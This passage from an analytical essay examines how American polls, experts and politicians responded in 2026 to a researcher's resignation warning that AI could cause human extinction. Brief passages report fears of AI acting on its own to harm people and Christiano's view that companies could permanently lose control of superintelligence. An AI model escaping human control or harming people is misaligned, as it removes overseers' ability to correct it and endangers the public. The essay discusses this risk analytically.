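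These complaints are weaker against Coxon's claim that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone than against his claim that neither company was acting responsibly. His colleagues confirmed the first claim under their own names within days, and leaked emails would hardly have made it more convincing. He offered little evidence for the second, and his remark that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety weakens it further, unless taking part in the race is irresponsible in itself, which seems to be what he meant.

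Forlini also defended the post. She thought Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak, because they wouldn't feel obliged to prove everything first. Amodei's essay supplied some of the missing proposals four days later, though he headed one of the companies Coxon had accused.

Lambert considers Coxon sincere but thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. He would rather debate disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure or the misuse of biology. To him, employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, seem to work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. He also doubts the central step in their argument, that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that people lose control. In his view, models are superhuman in mathematics and programming but still weak in intuition and creativity, and human decisions about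 a company's resources will slow the process down.

Lambert concedes that these researchers have been "right again and again" about AI's progress, more so than he was, but he doesn't think this makes their next forecast right. Their record still makes it hard to dismiss them as carried away by enthusiasm, because the same enthusiasm was behind forecasts that came true. A slowdown can also make sense even if the danger is uncertain, so Lambert would need to show that the chance of extinction is negligible, which is much harder than showing that the researchers might be wrong.

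Other experts were divided too. Gary Marcus said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate of the risk of extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, wrote that if companies built superintelligence without better alignment, they would probably lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die.

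Some readers took Hubinger's confirmation for marketing, as it came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion. But the confirmation seemed unlikely to attract investors. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded by demanding that Anthropic postpone the sale until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims.

### The September polls

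Soon afterwards, on 13–15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent significant and 26 percent moderate. Landymore adds that 22 percent thought it very small or non-existent. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48 to 31 percent.

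Few people trust AI companies, but about half of those surveyed thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

SSRS surveyed 1,206 adults for CNN on 16 and 17 September, according to a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려"*. When asked about the possibility that AI will one day surpass human intelligence, 88 percent were more concerned and 12 percent more excited. Seventy-one percent said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports that 85 percent of Democrats, 67 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans held this view.

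Differences between the questions may help explain why CNN's 88 percent is so much higher than the 52 percent in Pew's June survey who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. CNN's two answers add up to 100 percent, which suggests that its question, unlike Pew's, had no middle answer. CNN also asked about machines cleverer than people, which is a more alarming subject than AI in daily life.

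News reports made some of the results sound more dramatic than they were. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reported that 90 percent were more fearful than excited about AI's rapid development. The Yeshiva World put that figure at three-quarters and reported nearly nine in ten only for AI that surpasses human intelligence. The International Business Times article also said that two-thirds of Americans rated the danger to humanity as "moderate", but only 26 percent chose that answer, and most of the rest chose something worse. Landymore's headline called the majority "terrified", which hardly describes people who see a moderate risk.

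Other polls found that most people wanted companies to slow down but not necessarily stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports this in its headline and adds that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In a national survey that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Seventy-three percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People were more worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent), which was the main subject of Coxon's warning.

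The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research also asked about the pace of AI development, and 64 percent of respondents called it too fast, Scripps News reported on 8 October in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

### The same questions, before and after

These polls show that Americans were worried in September, but most of the polls can't show whether Coxon made them worried. Measuring his effect requires a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after his post.

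In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, 53 percent did. The share who expected more good than harm was 34 percent both times. Negative answers had risen sharply in the year before March, so most of the shift against AI on this measure came before Coxon resigned.

The share of Americans who say AI is advancing too quickly looks just as flat, although different organisations asked the question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 percent in February, one point below AP-NORC's October figure. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in May.

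Neither question mentions extinction, and a person can become more worried about extinction without changing her mind about AI in her daily life. Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. In late 2024 the figure was 36 percent of 1,110 adults, MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) found that it rose again during 2025, so fear of extinction was already rising more than a year before the resignation.

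The September 2026 result shows a political divide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned grew from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share among conservatives barely changed.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
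| AI is advancing or developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (October 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |

Much of the liberals' increase may have come before September. They had other reasons to grow more alarmed, including Donald Trump's return to office and the hacking incidents. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans angry about AI had already risen from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

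Coxon's warning, the best-known about AI so far, had no clear effect on answers to the few general questions that pollsters repeated. In 2023, Hinton's warning and the open letters had far less reach on X, yet the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points in less than eight months. By 2026, many of the people whom a warning could persuade may already have been worried. The table also can't rule out that Coxon changed how seriously people take extinction in particular. To find out, pollsters would have needed to ask specifically about extinction in late August and repeat the survey two weeks later.

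### Bills, a "hoax" and an accord

Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and called senators to a briefing on the subject. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create oversight of advanced models. Another bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced development until the government had set safety rules. In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and a "comprehensive testing regime". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence.

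Lichtenberg considers this response more immediate and more bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning he lists. It was certainly faster. But the 2023 warnings also had political consequences, since the Bletchley Park summit and President Biden's executive order on AI both followed within six months of the statement on extinction.

The Trump administration was hostile at first. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, called the alarm a "doom loop". He was not a neutral judge, because his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models. On 14 September, the Associated Press article *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* reported that Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity. International Business Times quotes a statement in which he blamed "many Hoaxes" on the Democrats. Many of his own supporters disagreed with him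 about the risk. In Politico's poll, 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters.

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the leading AI companies adopted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* in November. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

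Trump's later statements were mixed. In early November, Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

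The accord gained deadlines in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

This is much less than most Americans say they want. In Quinnipiac University's September survey, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed down. A company can drop a voluntary commitment if it changes its mind, and outside auditors can check its controls without slowing its research. Still, the administration was setting safety deadlines less than three months after it had called the danger a hoax.

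Coxon's part in this is uncertain. The accord came three weeks after his post, but also after the hacking incidents, Amodei's call for a slowdown and a series of alarming polls. Congressional elections were five weeks away, so the president had good reason to appear in charge of AI whether or not he had read Coxon's post. Governors were also acting against data centres for reasons of their own. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, had announced a moratorium on the largest ones in July, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a pause in permits in late September, citing the electricity grid and water supply.

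### Did attention last?

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the American economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in public concern about problems such as pollution. At first, experts and campaigners worry about a problem that most people ignore. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people feel confident that the problem can be dealt with quickly. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest fades as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened by the solution, and many get bored. The problem then gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

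The first two stages fit AI in 2026 reasonably well. Researchers had worried for years, and then a dramatic resignation alarmed the public. The third may have begun within weeks, since Trump objected that regulation would put the US at a disadvantage in its competition with China. But Downs's stages are loose enough to fit many issues in hindsight, and three months is a short time to judge a cycle that can last years.

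Extinction did not become a leading political issue even in September and October. In CNN's poll, 64 percent of registered voters said AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. But Americans still rarely named AI when Gallup asked them that autumn for the country's most important problem. The gap between how many people believed in the danger and how many treated it as a priority had hardly narrowed since Coxon resigned.

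Downs thought that attention was most likely to fade when a problem did not hurt most people in their daily lives. Extinction fits that description because it harms nobody until it happens, but data centres make noise and use a lot of water every day. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Concern about extinction may last longer if it stays linked to opposition to data centres, although a politician could satisfy a data centre's neighbours by moving it elsewhere.

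Researchers could measure how attention changed by counting news articles that mentioned extinction from AI each week from August to December. They should separately count articles that followed a new event, such as a resignation or a hacking incident, because steady coverage might reflect a series of new incidents rather than lasting interest.

Public attention may matter less once an institution exists. Downs observed that organisations and programmes created while people are worried often outlast the worry, and sometimes go on to do useful work. Safety teams and auditors could be examples, if the companies appoint them by the end of December and let them report bad news.
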